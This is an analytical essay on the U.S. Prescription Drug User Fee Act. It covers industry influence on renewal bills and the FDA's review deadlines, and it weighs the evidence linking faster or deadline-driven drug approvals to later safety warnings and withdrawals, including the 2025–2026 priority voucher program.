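Because Congress is under pressure to renew the fees on time, the renewal bill is a convenient place to put other changes to drug law. *The Prescription Drug User Fee Act: Much more than user fees* (Mitchell, Trivedi and Bach, 2022) reviewed every earlier renewal bill and the public comments and meeting minutes for the 2022 renewal. It found that the bills had changed the rules on the evidence needed for approval, faster routes to market, companies' involvement in FDA decisions, what companies may tell doctors, and the entry of generic drugs. It concluded that most of the policy changes favored industry by lowering standards, speeding up approval or giving companies a larger part in decisions.

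The 1997 renewal law, for example, allowed the FDA to accept one good clinical trial plus confirmatory evidence as proof that a drug works, where the agency had generally expected two trials. The law was the first comprehensive revision of food, drug and medical device law in 30 years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Food and Drug Administration Modernization Act of 1997*. Several of its changes wrote into law what the FDA had already started doing, so they may have changed the agency's behavior less than it would seem.

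Mitchell and colleagues argue that the FDA's need for the money, the urgency of each renewal and industry's required part in the talks "may advantage the industry". They seem right to be cautious, because a list of legal changes cannot show what Congress would have done if taxpayers had paid for drug review. Congress can also add its own provisions, so finding one in a renewal law does not prove that industry secured it in the talks.

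For terms that come out of the talks, the published minutes make it unusually easy to show that companies deliberately acted to influence regulation, which is often the hardest part of Carpenter and Moss's test for capture. Whether the public was harmed is much less clear, since a lower standard of evidence can also shorten the wait for useful drugs.

Some renewals have given the FDA more power over companies. Pharmaceutical Executive reported that the 2007 law expanded the agency's authority over drug marketing and labeling, let it require studies after approval and made clinical trials more transparent. Manufacturers still welcomed the law overall. It narrowed the new penalties for breaking the rules and left companies free to advertise new drugs to the public. Counting the provisions that favor industry would not show how much each one matters. The power to order safety studies may well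 matter more to patients than several minor concessions to companies.

### What the public and Congress can still change

The FDA publishes minutes of its sessions with industry, which gives outsiders some check on the talks. Without them, few people would know that industry had rejected the charge on rare-disease drugs. But the minutes of that two-hour session are only a few paragraphs long and attribute each position to "Industry" as a whole, so readers cannot tell which companies wanted what.

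Public comment on the full draft comes late. At FDA's *Public Meeting on the Recommendations for Prescription Drug User Fee Act* (2026), held four months after the talks ended, officials from BIO and PhRMA presented the proposals alongside FDA staff. Then 22 public speakers shared 75 minutes, a little over three minutes each. The FDA can revise the draft in response to comments (Holland & Knight, 2026), but any large change would presumably require renegotiating with industry.

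Elected officials have more power than the members of the public who speak at meetings. The FDA's parent department and the White House budget office had to clear the agreement before it was published, according to American Action Forum's *PDUFA VIII* (2026). The proposals on American trials show that an administration can put its own priorities into the deal. Congress then has to pass the law, including every change to the fees, but the review goals are in the commitment letter, which reaches Congress as a finished agreement.

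In 2022 the FDA sent Congress the letter, proposed legal text, the reasons for that text and a summary of public comments (Congressional Record, 2022). In May 2026, patient and consumer groups asked whether the agency would publish its proposed legal text for PDUFA VIII as well as the letter. According to its minutes, the FDA agreed to consider publishing the text, which would depart from past practice.

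Congress can also run out of time to add its own changes. In 2022 lawmakers wanted the renewal to include reforms of diagnostic tests, dietary supplements and cosmetics, but dropped them as the deadline approached, according to RAPS's *Sigh of relief as Congress reauthorizes user fee*. Pharmaceutical Executive's *FDA Keeps Its User Fees, but Fails to Gain Important Reforms* (2022) explains that Congress passed a "skinny" renewal as part of a spending bill needed to keep the government open. The fees were renewed on time, but the deadline delayed changes that industry and the FDA had not negotiated. Congress passed the cosmetics reforms only that December, in a separate spending law.

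PDUFA VIII could run into similar trouble. When the talks began, BioCentury's *As PDUFA VIII talks begin, FDA wants 'America First' on the table* (2025) predicted that the White House or Congress would be tempted to use the renewal as leverage. Democrats won control of Congress in the November 2026 midterm elections. In RAPS's *FDA official expects user fee reauthorization despite midterm shakeup*, a senior FDA official said the result was unlikely to affect the renewal. Hobbs expected the new majority to bring the industry drug-pricing bills and oversight hearings, but also to defend normal procedure at the FDA more firmly. The proposal is due on January 15, 2027, less than two weeks after the new Congress takes office.

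## Review deadlines and the quality of approval decisions

The best-known goals in the commitment letter are the deadlines for deciding on new drugs. These deadlines don't dictate what the FDA decides, so in principle the agency could work faster without lowering its standards. Carpenter and several FDA economists have disagreed since 2008 about whether it did.

### How the review clock works

The FDA aims to act on 90% of standard applications within 10 months and 90% of priority applications within 6. A drug can get priority review if no satisfactory treatment exists for the disease, or if it would be a significant improvement on products already on the market. The 1997 renewal cut the goal for standard applications in stages from the original 12 months to 10.

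For most applications, the review clock starts when the FDA receives them. Since the 2012 renewal, it has started 60 days later for new molecular entities, because the agency first checks that the application is complete enough to review. A company that submits a standard application for a new molecular entity on January 1 can expect an answer around the start of the following January. With a priority application, it can expect one in early September of the same year.

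The FDA can also meet its goal by turning the drug down. A complete response letter ends the review cycle. If the company resubmits, the FDA has a new goal of two months if the company had only minor points to answer and six if it sends a lot of new material. If a company submits a major amendment during a review, such as the results of another trial, the FDA may take three more months. The PDUFA VIII draft would add a similar extension for factory problems.

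*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) argues that the FDA is under strong pressure to meet its review deadlines, even though no law fines it for a late decision and the 90% target leaves room for some difficult cases to overrun. Missed goals are publicly visible, and repeated misses could put at risk the fees that pay the agency's staff. A bad approval may take years to come to light, and people may never connect it with a hurried review.

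The pressure to decide mostly ends at the goal date, because a decision that is a day late counts as a miss, the same as one that is a year late. If reviewers respond to this pressure, approvals should cluster just before the date and become less frequent after it.

### How approvals bunch around the goal date

To check, Carpenter and colleagues took 1,034 new molecular entities that the FDA approved between 1950 and 2008. For each month of review, they estimated how likely the agency was to approve a drug that it had not approved already. They adjusted for the size of the drug center's staff and for which large company had applied. These are their figures for priority drugs under the six-month goal:

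| Month of review | Chance of approval, relative to before the fees |
|---|---|
| 4 | 2.1 times |
| 5 | 1.2 times |
| 6 | 17.5 times |
| 7 | 11.1 times |
| 8 | 1.5 times |
| 9 | 9.7 times |
| 10 | 2.1 times |

The paper describes this as an eightfold jump in approvals from month 4 to month 6, which seems slightly off. The numbers appear to compare each month of review with the same month before the fees, because the paper also gives figures for those earlier years, and each one is the reciprocal of the matching figure above. Either way, the FDA had become far more likely to approve a drug in month 6, when the deadline fell, than it was at that stage before the fees.

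The second peak, in month 9, probably comes from major amendments, which extend a six-month deadline to nine months. Standard drugs had a similar pattern. Under the 12-month goal, approvals rose most in month 12. Under the 10-month goal, they rose most in month 10 and again in month 13, although the drop between those months was too small to be statistically significant. Before the fees, standard approvals did not bunch around month 10 or month 12.

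Bunching does no harm by itself, since a reviewer who finishes in the last permitted week may just have used all the time available. The study left out drugs the FDA turned down, partly because the agency does not consistently release data on them, so it cannot show whether refusals bunch too. They presumably do, because a refusal also meets the goal.

### Withdrawals and warnings after deadline approvals

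In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Carpenter, Evan Zucker and the Harvard physician Jerry Avorn had already looked for harm from the deadlines. They studied 313 new molecular entities that the FDA reviewed under the fee program. The agency approved 97 of them in the two months before a deadline and was 3.4 times as likely to approve a drug in that window as at other times.

The drugs from that window later had 5.5 times the odds of a safety withdrawal compared with the other drugs (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 27.8). The odds ratio for a new boxed warning, the most serious kind of label warning, was 4.4 (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 20.5). Companies were also more likely to stop selling at least one dosage form of these drugs.

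Intervals this wide mean that the true effect could be anything from slight to enormous. The reason is easy to see in the raw counts for withdrawals. Companies withdrew 7 of the 97 deadline drugs, leaving 90 on the market, and 4 of the other 216, leaving 212. The crude odds ratio is

(7 ÷ 90) ÷ (4 ÷ 212) ≈ 4.1.

The published figure of 5.5 is higher because it adjusts for other differences between the drugs. Both rest on 11 withdrawals, so a mistake about when the FDA approved one or two of them would matter a great deal:

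| Withdrawals moved to "other times" | Deadline drugs withdrawn | Other drugs withdrawn | Crude odds ratio | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 of 97 | 4 of 216 | 4.1 | 1.2 to 14.4 |
| One | 6 of 96 | 5 of 217 | 2.8 | 0.8 to 9.5 |
| Two | 5 of 95 | 6 of 218 | 2.0 | 0.6 to 6.6 |

An odds ratio of 1 would mean no difference. Reclassifying a single drug is enough to bring 1 inside the interval, and reclassifying two halves the estimate. This isn't evidence that any drugs were misclassified, but it does show that the finding on withdrawals depends on the accuracy of a handful of approval dates, which is roughly what the two sides went on to argue about.

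### The FDA's objections and the 2012 study

Clark Nardinelli, Michael Lanthier and Robert Temple, all at the FDA, replied in the same journal later in 2008. They reported errors in the data and found no robust link between deadlines and safety problems. Carpenter maintained the claim. The 2012 study extended the analysis to 337 drugs the FDA approved between 1993 and 2007 and again found more safety problems among those approved in the last two months before a deadline.

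| Later event | Odds ratio in 2008 (95% interval) | Odds ratio in 2012 (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Safety withdrawal | 5.5 (1.3 to 27.8) | 6.9 (1.5 to 32) |
| New boxed warning | 4.4 (1.2 to 20.5) | 3.3 (1.2 to 8.7) |
| Dosage form discontinued | 3.3 (1.5 to 7.5) | 1.5 (0.8 to 2.9) |

The 2012 intervals are calculated from the standard errors in the paper. They are still very wide for withdrawals but narrower for boxed warnings. Deadline drugs also had about 70% more safety alerts (letters and public notices about a danger). The two studies must share most of their drugs, so the later one is more a fuller version of the same test than an independent confirmation.

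Carpenter and colleagues compared drugs for the same disease and adjusted for priority status, the year of submission, how many drugs for the disease were already on sale and how many drugs the company had previously brought to market. The company's record bears on capture because, if reviewers went easy on companies they knew well, drugs from experienced companies should have had more problems. Each earlier approval was associated with 3% higher odds of a boxed warning, which would add up for a large firm, but the result did not reach the usual threshold for statistical significance. Earlier approvals had no clear link with withdrawals.

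In *Time Enough for Safety*, FDA economists Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli reanalyzed the study's posted data. They report that the data contained several clear errors and that the analysis left out obvious confounding variables, other factors that could produce a link between deadlines and harm. After they cleaned the data and added plausible confounders, the link was neither robust nor statistically significant.

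Confounding is a serious worry here because the drugs the FDA approves near a deadline are not a random sample. Reviewers can finish an easy application early, but a drug with an ambiguous side effect in its trials is likely to take all the time they have. Such a drug would be more likely to have safety problems later even if nobody had rushed, so researchers could wrongly attribute those problems to the deadline.

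Carpenter and his colleagues partly answered this in one of their checks. They compared deadline drugs with drugs that the FDA had approved at the same stage of review before the fees existed, when there was no deadline at that stage, and the result held. This is a better comparison than one with drugs approved at other times under the fees, because a difficult application would have reached that stage in either period. But medicine and drug monitoring also changed between the two periods, and the check does not address the alleged errors in the data.

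In *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals*, Schick, Miller and colleagues at the FDA (2017) tested whether anything the agency could easily measure during a review predicted later safety problems. According to RAPS, the study covered more than 200 drugs submitted since November 1997 and launched before 2010. Companies withdrew 11 of these for safety reasons, and 30 received a new boxed warning. Neither how close the approval was to the goal date nor the size of the clinical trials predicted either outcome. Drugs that had a boxed warning from the start or had received priority review did have more problems.

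With only 11 withdrawals, though, this study's data were as limited as Carpenter's, so its failure to find a link is weak evidence that none exists. The FDA economists were also defending their own employer's work. That doesn't make their corrections wrong, but it is a reason to want an independent check.

Researchers outside the dispute published a study that same year. *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds* (Brennan, 2017) describes how Nicholas Downing of Brigham and Women's Hospital and his colleagues followed 222 new drugs and biologics (medicines made from living cells) that the FDA approved from 2001 through 2010. Over a median of 11.7 years, they counted 123 safety events, and near-deadline approvals had significantly more of them. The events were 61 boxed warnings, 59 FDA safety communications and only three withdrawals, so the study supports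 Carpenter on warnings but provides almost no evidence about withdrawals.

Pharmacy Times' *Drug Safety Concerns Often Noted After Receiving FDA Approval* reports that Downing's group also found significantly fewer safety events among drugs that the FDA had reviewed in under 200 days. A priority review that finishes on time takes about 180 days, so these drugs probably include many priority drugs approved at their deadline. A short review doesn't seem to be dangerous in itself. The finding fits the idea that the FDA approves simple applications quickly and takes until close to the deadline on troublesome ones.

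A link between deadline approvals and later warnings seems fairly likely, since two groups found it and the number of events was reasonable. It is much less certain that time pressure causes the link. The claim about withdrawals is too fragile to rely on. All these studies cover drugs approved before the review clock for new molecular entities was extended by 60 days. That extension may have relieved some of the time pressure.

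### What a rushed review might miss

A rushed reviewer could approve a drug that a reviewer with more time would have rejected. Rushing could also leave errors in the label of a drug that deserved approval. The FDA approves a drug for particular uses at particular doses, and it settles the label's wording, including the warnings, near the end of the review. If time runs out then, the label could give the wrong dose or omit a warning about a dangerous combination.

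In a 2003 survey by their department's inspector general, which Carpenter and colleagues cite, FDA staff worried that they had too little time to debate applications and consult outside advisers, and that they were rushing to finish labels. The advisory committees might have caught some of what staff missed. In a sample of 26 committee meetings on new molecular entities in 2008, members discussed the label at every meeting, and the discussion was cursory at only two.

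Carpenter's group found that the FDA consulted advisory committees less often after the deadlines began. It also seemed to consult them less for drugs approved near the deadline than for drugs approved at other times, but this difference was statistically significant in only one of two models. Part of the reason may be that some of these drugs were straightforward and gave the agency less reason to call a meeting. But that would not explain why drugs approved near the deadline later had more safety problems.

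Schick, Miller and colleagues came to nearly the opposite view about what reviewers could have done. They concluded that serious problems after approval are not discernible in the data available during a review, and so "might not be avoidable using current review data". This is certainly true of some dangers. A side effect that strikes one patient in 20,000 will probably not appear in a trial of 3,000 people, however long reviewers study the results. But the study used easily quantified measures, such as trial size, and a careful reader of a long application might notice something not reflected in any of them.

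To test whether time pressure leads reviewers to miss dangers, researchers could check the applications for drugs that later received boxed warnings and see whether the trial data already contained signs of the danger. If those signs appeared more often in drugs approved near a deadline than in the others, time pressure would explain the missed dangers much better than bad luck.

If deadlines do cause harm, the industry is partly responsible because it bargained for them, but they can cause harm without any reviewer favoring a sponsor. The deadlines also seem to have hurt some of the patients who had campaigned for faster review. The 2012 paper quotes an AIDS activist who regretted that the campaign for speed had brought toxic drugs to market without rigorous evidence that they worked.

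### Rushing toward dates that no one set

Reviewers also seem to hurry when no goal date is involved. In *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020) studied which days of the year regulators approve drugs, using 3,312 American approvals from 1980 to 2016 and 4,871 approvals from 1980 to 2014 in the European Union, Britain, Japan, China and South Korea.

December had 15% of American approvals and 21% of those abroad, compared with about 8% if regulators had spread approvals evenly over the year. Approvals also rose at the end of every month. American regulators approved about 45% more drugs in the last ten days or so of a month than in either of the earlier ten-day periods, and regulators abroad approved about 50% more.

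Holidays had a similar effect, but only where people celebrate them. American approvals increased in the week before Thanksgiving, and approvals in other countries did not. In the three Asian countries, approvals increased in the week before Lunar New Year, which had no such effect in America or Europe. (Japan is an odd member of that group, as it has celebrated New Year on January 1 since the 1870s.)

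Formal targets don't explain this well. They run from the date a company applies, so they fall throughout the year, and they vary by regulator. The European Medicines Agency has 210 days for a normal review, and the Japanese regulator has 360. The FDA also doesn't seem to be trying to raise the yearly total it reports, because its reporting year ends in September. Cohen and colleagues think regulators like to finish pending work before a break or a new year.

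They then compared reports of side effects, using American and European data. Among drugs for the same disease approved in the same year, those approved in December had about 20% more reports. The American estimate was only borderline statistically significant, while the European one was stronger. Drugs approved at the end of a month, or in America in the week before Thanksgiving, also had more reports.

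When December's share of a year's drug approvals was 9 percentage points (one standard deviation) higher, each drug approved that December had about 10% more reported side effects in the United States. Regulators may have hurried more when they had a bigger backlog at the end of the year.

Two findings count against the explanation that December drugs were different to begin with. The American result held after adjustment for how many people used each drug, which matters because a popular drug will have more reports than an unpopular one even if it is safer. December drugs were also no more novel in their chemistry or biological targets, which counts against the idea that regulators save their hardest cases for the end of the year.

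Companies might also submit weak applications in February, or in June for priority review, so that the decisions fall due in a busy December. Cohen and colleagues checked this with American drugs and found that those with an expected December decision had no more reported side effects than others. Drugs the FDA actually approved in December did have more, whenever their decisions were due. This is one of the better pieces of evidence that the problem comes from the review and not from the drug, though it is indirect because nobody watched the reviewers work.

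The paper also puts a rough number on the harm. Regulators in the United States and the EU together approved about 77 drugs each December, and drugs approved at other times had about 1,200 reports each. A 20% increase therefore comes to

77 × 1,200 × 0.20 ≈ 18,500 extra reports a year.

About 7.6% of American reports involved a death, which gives roughly 1,400 extra deaths a year. Other assumptions raise the estimate to as many as 9,000. These estimates are very uncertain, because a report records only that someone suspected a drug, often in a patient who was already very ill, and the calculation assumes that a less hurried review would have prevented every extra death. The researchers also point out that they counted only harms. If regulators are usually too cautious, a hasty approval could do more good than harm, though it seems unlikely that the right amount of caution would drop just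 before Thanksgiving.

Cohen and colleagues suggest that a hurried regulator might approve a drug rather than reject it because people judge agencies by how many drugs they approve, and because a rejection brings immediate protest from the company and often from patients. The harm from a bad approval usually appears years later. This pressure to approve runs against the fear of blame that Miller described. Both probably exist, and which is stronger may depend on how soon the harm would become visible and whether anyone is waiting for the drug.

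The study weakens the case for blaming the fees for the rush, because reviewers apparently also hurry at the end of November, when no fee agreement sets a goal. It cannot show how an agency with no industry money would behave, since several of these regulators also charge companies. Paying for drug review from taxes, or abolishing the goal dates, might remove only one of the reasons to rush. Cohen and colleagues suggest dealing with the rush directly, for example by spacing approvals evenly over the year or looking again at drugs approved in the busiest weeks.

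### Reviews in one or two months

In June 2025 the FDA announced a program with much shorter deadlines than any in the fee agreement. It offered selected companies a Commissioner's National Priority Voucher, which was supposed to cut review time from 10–12 months to 1–2 months. Makary, then the commissioner, presented it as a necessary experiment. The FDA named the first nine winners that October, and Axios' *FDA chief's bid to speed drug reviews hits turbulence* (2026) counted 18 vouchers by the following January.

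McGovern (2026) reports in *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program* that a drug had to serve at least one of five national priorities to qualify. The priorities were responding to a public health crisis, providing an innovative treatment, meeting a large unmet medical need, making medicines in the United States, and making them affordable. The last two have little to do with how quickly reviewers can check a drug's safety.

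Companies with a voucher got closer contact with FDA staff and could submit applications in parts, so reviewers could start before the official clock did. A two-month review might therefore involve more than two months of work. FDA's *Commissioner's National Priority Voucher (CNPV) Pilot Program* explains that the usual review teams made their own recommendations and then discussed them with a council of officials from across the agency. The final decision stayed with the FDA center responsible for the product, and the legal standard for approval did not change.

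Some reviewers working on an eagerly awaited obesity pill said they had been told they could skip certain regulatory steps to meet senior officials' deadlines, according to The Independent's *Legal questions swirl around FDA's new expedited drug program*. In the past, career scientists and their immediate supervisors had nearly always made approval decisions. Newsday reported that FDA leaders were unsure which officials had the legal authority to sign off on voucher drugs.

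Several people with long experience of drug review thought the timetable was unrealistic. Aaron Kesselheim, a Harvard professor who studies drug regulation, told The Independent that such short reviews had no scientific precedent and that the agency lacked the resources to do them in the usual detail. Richard Pazdur, who briefly ran the FDA's drug center in 2025, said the program should aim for efficiency, not speed (Bloomberg Law, *Former FDA Drug Chief Warns About Focus on Speed in Voucher Plan*, 2026). Peter Stein, a former head of the Office of New Drugs, called the timeline almost "an insult to the FDA reviewers" (RAPS, *DIA*).

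Reuters' *US FDA delays two drug reviews in new voucher program* (2026) describes internal documents in which agency scientists raised concerns about the safety and effectiveness of two drugs, including the death of a patient who was taking one of them. The FDA delayed both reviews. Reviewers of one drug, Disc Medicine's treatment for a rare blood disorder, were worried about the trial data and the risk of abuse, and the FDA delayed that review by two weeks. In these cases, the deadlines could move when reviewers found a problem, although two weeks is not long to resolve one.

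By November 2026, the FDA had awarded 22 vouchers and approved 12 of the drugs that received them. McGovern reports that the program brought approval forward by eight months or more for several of the 12. That could matter a lot to patients. One of the approved drugs was the first gene therapy for a genetic form of deafness. Others, such as a higher dose of the obesity drug Wegovy, whose active ingredient doctors already knew well, probably needed less scrutiny than an entirely new drug. Some might have been approved quickly without a voucher. The FDA approved daraxonrasib, for advanced pancreatic cancer, on a timeline typical of its existing procedures for breakthrough cancer drugs.

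It is too early to tell whether the short reviews missed anything, and there may never be enough voucher drugs to find out. In Carpenter's 2008 data, companies eventually withdrew about 7% of the drugs approved near a deadline. At that rate, 12 approvals would lead to fewer than one withdrawal on average, so seeing none would be weak evidence that the reviews were sound. Researchers could get an answer sooner by comparing the reviews themselves. They could check whether reviewers of voucher drugs asked sponsors fewer questions, consulted fewer outside experts or left more safety studies until after approval than reviewers of similar drugs without vouchers.

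The pressure behind the vouchers came more from political appointees than from user fees. Critics told Axios that the selection process was opaque and driven by appointees. The program also drew scrutiny over whether it favored companies that had met President Trump's demands, such as lower drug prices. After an executive order on psychedelic drugs in April 2026, the FDA gave vouchers to three companies developing psychedelic and related treatments for depression and post-traumatic stress disorder. Companies that want a quick review under such a program have good reason to please the administration, whatever they pay in fees.

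The program may already be over. The FDA has awarded no vouchers since Makary left in May 2026, and Reuters reported on November 12 that the agency had shelved it. One source said FDA leaders had told companies that their applications would stay open but would not advance. The health department denies this and says the agency is using comments from a public hearing in June to refine the program. Career scientists are again in charge of the review timelines for the nine drugs still in the program.

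## Faster review, drug safety and patient benefit since 1992

The vouchers shortened reviews for a few drugs, but the fee program had already shortened them for new drugs in general. Review times fell from 24.2 months in 1992 to 14.2 months in 2002. Grabowski and Wang (2008) report in *Do Faster FDA Drug Reviews Adversely Affect Patient Safety?* that Ernst Berndt and colleagues (2005) credited PDUFA with about two thirds of the drop. Reviews had been getting shorter before the fees began, and PDUFA sped up that trend.

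User fees seem to have sped up reviews mainly by paying for staff. Carpenter, Chernew and Smith (2003) studied 843 applications submitted between 1977 and 2000 and found that reviews became 3.3 months shorter for every 100 people the FDA added. The amount of money for staff appeared to matter much more than its source. HealthDay reported that staffing had been rising for about five years before PDUFA took effect. If the source did matter much less, Congress could probably have bought much of the same speed with taxpayers' money.

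Researchers disagree much more about whether faster review made drugs less safe, and only a few have tried to measure what patients gained from it.

### Why theory doesn't settle the question

Grabowski and Wang use a diagram to show why PDUFA could have made drugs either riskier or safer. It plots the safety risk of a typical new drug against the time the FDA spends reviewing it. The curve slopes downward because reviewers with more time can catch more problems. Pressing the agency to decide sooner moves it along the curve toward more risk. Hiring more reviewers lowers the whole curve because a bigger staff can do more checking in the same time.

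Suppose review time falls from T₁ to T₂, and call the curves before and after the hiring R_old and R_new. The total change in risk is

R_new(T₂) − R_old(T₁) = [R_old(T₂) − R_old(T₁)] − [R_old(T₂) − R_new(T₂)].

The first bracket is the risk that deadlines would have added without new staff, and the second is the risk that the new staff remove. PDUFA introduced deadlines and new staff at the same time, so the total change in risk could be positive or negative.

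Other changes also affected the curve in those years. Companies tested new drugs on more patients, which should have lowered it. But the FDA also lost a source of information about side effects too rare to show up in trials. Until the mid-1990s, most new drugs went on sale in Europe or elsewhere first, so the agency could learn from patients there. *Eliminating the U.S. drug lag* (Olson, 2013) cites a count in which the number of new drugs launched first in the United States rose from 44 in 1982–1992 to 156 in 1993–2003, while the number launched first in the European Union fell from 260 to 151.

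The diagram also helps explain why studies can seem to conflict when they are measuring different things. Comparing fast reviews with slow ones mostly measures the slope of the curve. Comparing drugs from before and after 1992 measures the total change, including the effects of everything else that happened in medicine over those years. Fast reviews could therefore be riskier than slow ones even if the extra staff had made new drugs safer overall.

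### Reports of serious side effects

Mary Olson has done most of the research linking faster drug review to patient harm. In *Pharmaceutical Policy Change and the Safety of New Drugs*, Olson (2002) analyzed reports of suspected side effects sent to the FDA about drugs it approved from 1990 to 1995. After adjusting for characteristics of the drugs and their patients, she found that drugs with shorter reviews had more reports of hospitalization or death.

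*The risk we bear* (Olson, 2008) extended the analysis to approvals through 2001 and added more controls, including how many people used each drug, what disease it treated, how novel it was, whether it had a boxed warning, and whether and for how long it had been on sale abroad. The 310 drugs had 96,751 reports of serious reactions in their first two years, 17,797 of which involved a death, according to the federal Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality's *Faster new drug review is linked to more adverse drug reactions*. A review that was 10 months shorter was associated with 12% more serious reactions. Review times fell by 10 months between 1992 and 2002, so if speed was the cause, the decade's acceleration increased serious reactions by roughly 12%.

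Once Olson accounted for review speed, the fees had little further link with side effects. This is some evidence against the idea that reviewers were lenient with companies because the companies were paying. Any harm seems to have come from the faster reviews that the fees funded.

Grabowski and Wang, by contrast, found no statistically significant link between review time and serious reactions or hospitalizations. They studied 293 of the 328 new drugs the FDA approved from 1992 to 2002, counting reports of serious reactions in the year of launch and the two years after. They controlled for sales, novelty, type of drug, patients' age and sex, boxed warnings at approval, and time on sale abroad. One version of the analysis linked shorter reviews to more reported deaths, but they suspected that a few unusual drugs were responsible.

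They thought their results differed from Olson's mainly because they had controlled for boxed warnings and foreign experience. That may explain the difference from the 2002 study, but it can't explain the difference from the 2008 study, which controlled for both and still found a link.

The two studies also measured drug use differently. Grabowski and Wang had sales data covering pharmacies and hospitals, while Olson relied on a federal health survey. She later acknowledged that even a large survey can miss drugs for rare diseases. The difference in measurement could matter a good deal, since widely used drugs generate more reports.

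Their results are also closer than their conclusions suggest. In one version of Grabowski and Wang's model, each month cut from a review has the same proportional effect on the number of reports. The coefficient for serious reactions is −0.006 per month, so a 10-month cut multiplies them by

e^(10 × 0.006) ≈ 1.06,

an increase of about 6%. In the version they preferred, the effect depends on the percentage change in review time, so here it is applied to a fall from 24 months to 14. The ranges in the table are approximate 95% intervals worked out from their published standard errors.

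| Reports of | Olson | Grabowski and Wang, preferred version | Grabowski and Wang, monthly version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious reactions | 12% more | 4% more (5% fewer to 15% more) | 6% more (2% fewer to 15% more) |
| Hospitalizations | 11% more | 6% more (4% fewer to 16% more) | 6% more (2% fewer to 15% more) |
| Deaths | 11% more | 7% more (7% fewer to 22% more) | 11% more (0% to 22% more) |

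All of Olson's estimates fall inside Grabowski and Wang's ranges. Their data are compatible with no effect, but also with one as large as she found. When they looked only at drugs submitted after the fees began, the estimated link with serious reactions was close to zero. This favors their reading, though that estimate was less precise.

They also tested whether drugs submitted under PDUFA were riskier in general, whatever their review times, and found no sign that they were. This test comes closer to measuring the program's total effect. But only 18% of their observations were of drugs submitted before the fees began in October 1992, and those drugs were unrepresentative. The study included only drugs approved in 1992 or later, so it missed many older applications that had been reviewed quickly. The standard drugs in the pre-fee group had taken an average of 43 months to review.

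### Which drugs get fast reviews

A drug's review time depends partly on the kind of drug it is. Priority drugs get the shortest reviews, and they tend to be riskier regardless of review time. Grabowski and Wang found that a priority drug had about 57 more reports of serious adverse reactions a year than an otherwise similar standard drug, while the average drug had 60. The increase was about 35 for drugs with accelerated approval and about 75 for biological products. Without good controls for these differences, faster review would look far more dangerous than it is.

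Counts of a drug's side effects can include harms that reviewers knew about when they approved it. The FDA reviewed the breast cancer drug Herceptin in slightly under five months in 1998, knowing that it raised the risk of heart failure, and approved it with a boxed warning. A patient who later developed heart failure would add to the count, even though reviewers had not missed the risk. In Grabowski and Wang's sample, 44% of drugs given accelerated approval had a boxed warning from the start, compared with 5% of standard drugs.

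Very ill patients also often get worse or die for reasons unrelated to the drug, and some of those cases end up in the reports. Olson adjusted for the type of disease or drug, as did Grabowski and Wang, but some patients are sicker than others with the same disease, and doctors may try a new drug first on those who have run out of other options.

Reporting is mostly voluntary, and many side effects go unreported. This could distort the comparison if doctors report a larger share of side effects for some drugs than for others. Grabowski and Wang suggest that doctors may be more curious about novel drugs and report more of their side effects. Since novel drugs also tend to get quick reviews, that would make fast review look worse than it is.

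Prior sales abroad are another complication. Grabowski and Wang estimate that a drug sold abroad for 12 months before its American launch had about 20 fewer serious reports a year than one launched first in the United States. *Eliminating the U.S. drug lag*, which covers approvals from 1990 to 2004, also finds that more time abroad was associated with fewer reactions. Oddly, it finds fewer serious reactions among drugs launched first in the United States than among those launched first elsewhere. Olson suggests that companies may bring their better applications to the FDA first. The pattern also held for novel drugs, which suggests that it did not arise simply because the drugs launched first in the United States were mostly close copies of existing ones.

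Review time may partly reflect the quality of the application. The strongest sign of this is a 2017 finding by Nicholas Downing's group that drugs reviewed in under 200 days had later safety events at 0.46 times the rate of other drugs (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 0.87), according to the abstract in PCOM Library's *Hot Topics*. The researchers suggest in KFF Health News' *Nearly 1 In 3 Recent FDA Drug Approvals Followed By Major Safety Actions* that some of the applications reviewed this quickly may have had clearer evidence of safety.

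This result points in the opposite direction from Olson's, but Olson counted reports from doctors and patients, while Downing's group counted FDA actions such as new boxed warnings. Neither could randomly assign drugs to fast or slow review. A study that measured the strength of each application before review began would be much more convincing than another that adjusted for disease and novelty.

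### Drugs withdrawn or given new warnings

Counting drug withdrawals avoids some of the problems with voluntary reports. Berndt and colleagues found that the proportion of new drugs withdrawn was about the same before and after the 1992 law, and the FDA and the Tufts Center for the Study of Drug Development reported similar results in 2005. But withdrawals are so rare that a real increase could easily go unnoticed, and by 2005 many of the drugs approved under the fee program had not been on sale for long.

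In *Era of faster FDA drug approval has also seen increased black-box warnings*, Frank, Himmelstein and colleagues (2014) tracked the new molecular entities the FDA approved between 1975 and 2009, for up to 16 years each in the main comparison, and counted how many received a new boxed warning or left the market for safety reasons. The rate rose from 21.2 per 100 drugs approved before the 1992 user-fee law to 26.7 per 100 approved after it, a statistically significant increase of about a quarter.

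Of the 748 drugs in the study, 114 received at least one boxed warning and 32 were withdrawn for safety reasons, according to The Hospitalist. NCPA, a free-market think tank, objected to adding the two together, arguing that a withdrawal may suggest the FDA should never have approved the drug, while a warning means the agency still wants patients to have it. The two outcomes do differ in severity, but a new boxed warning still means that patients took the drug, perhaps for years, without being told about a serious danger.

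A bigger problem is that the FDA's behavior changed. After the 2007 renewal, it could order more safety studies, which could reveal more problems in drugs that were no more dangerous than older ones. Half of the boxed warnings in the study came after a drug had been on sale for 12 years, and many drugs approved in the late 1990s reached that age after the FDA had gained its new powers.

*Does $760m a year of industry funding affect the FDA's drug approval process?* (Wolfe, 2014) suggests nearly the reverse, that the power to order later studies may have encouraged the FDA to approve drugs with safety questions still open. Sidney Wolfe coauthored the study and founded the Health Research Group at Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy organization. Counting warnings cannot show which of these explanations is right, but comparing what reviewers knew at approval with what the later studies found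 might.

Wolfe also points to 1997, when the FDA approved 39 new drugs. Companies eventually withdrew eight of them for safety reasons, more than from any other year in the study. Arguably, none of the eight was a breakthrough. They included three antibiotics from the same family, an appetite suppressant and a cholesterol drug, so patients could probably have waited for most of them without much harm.

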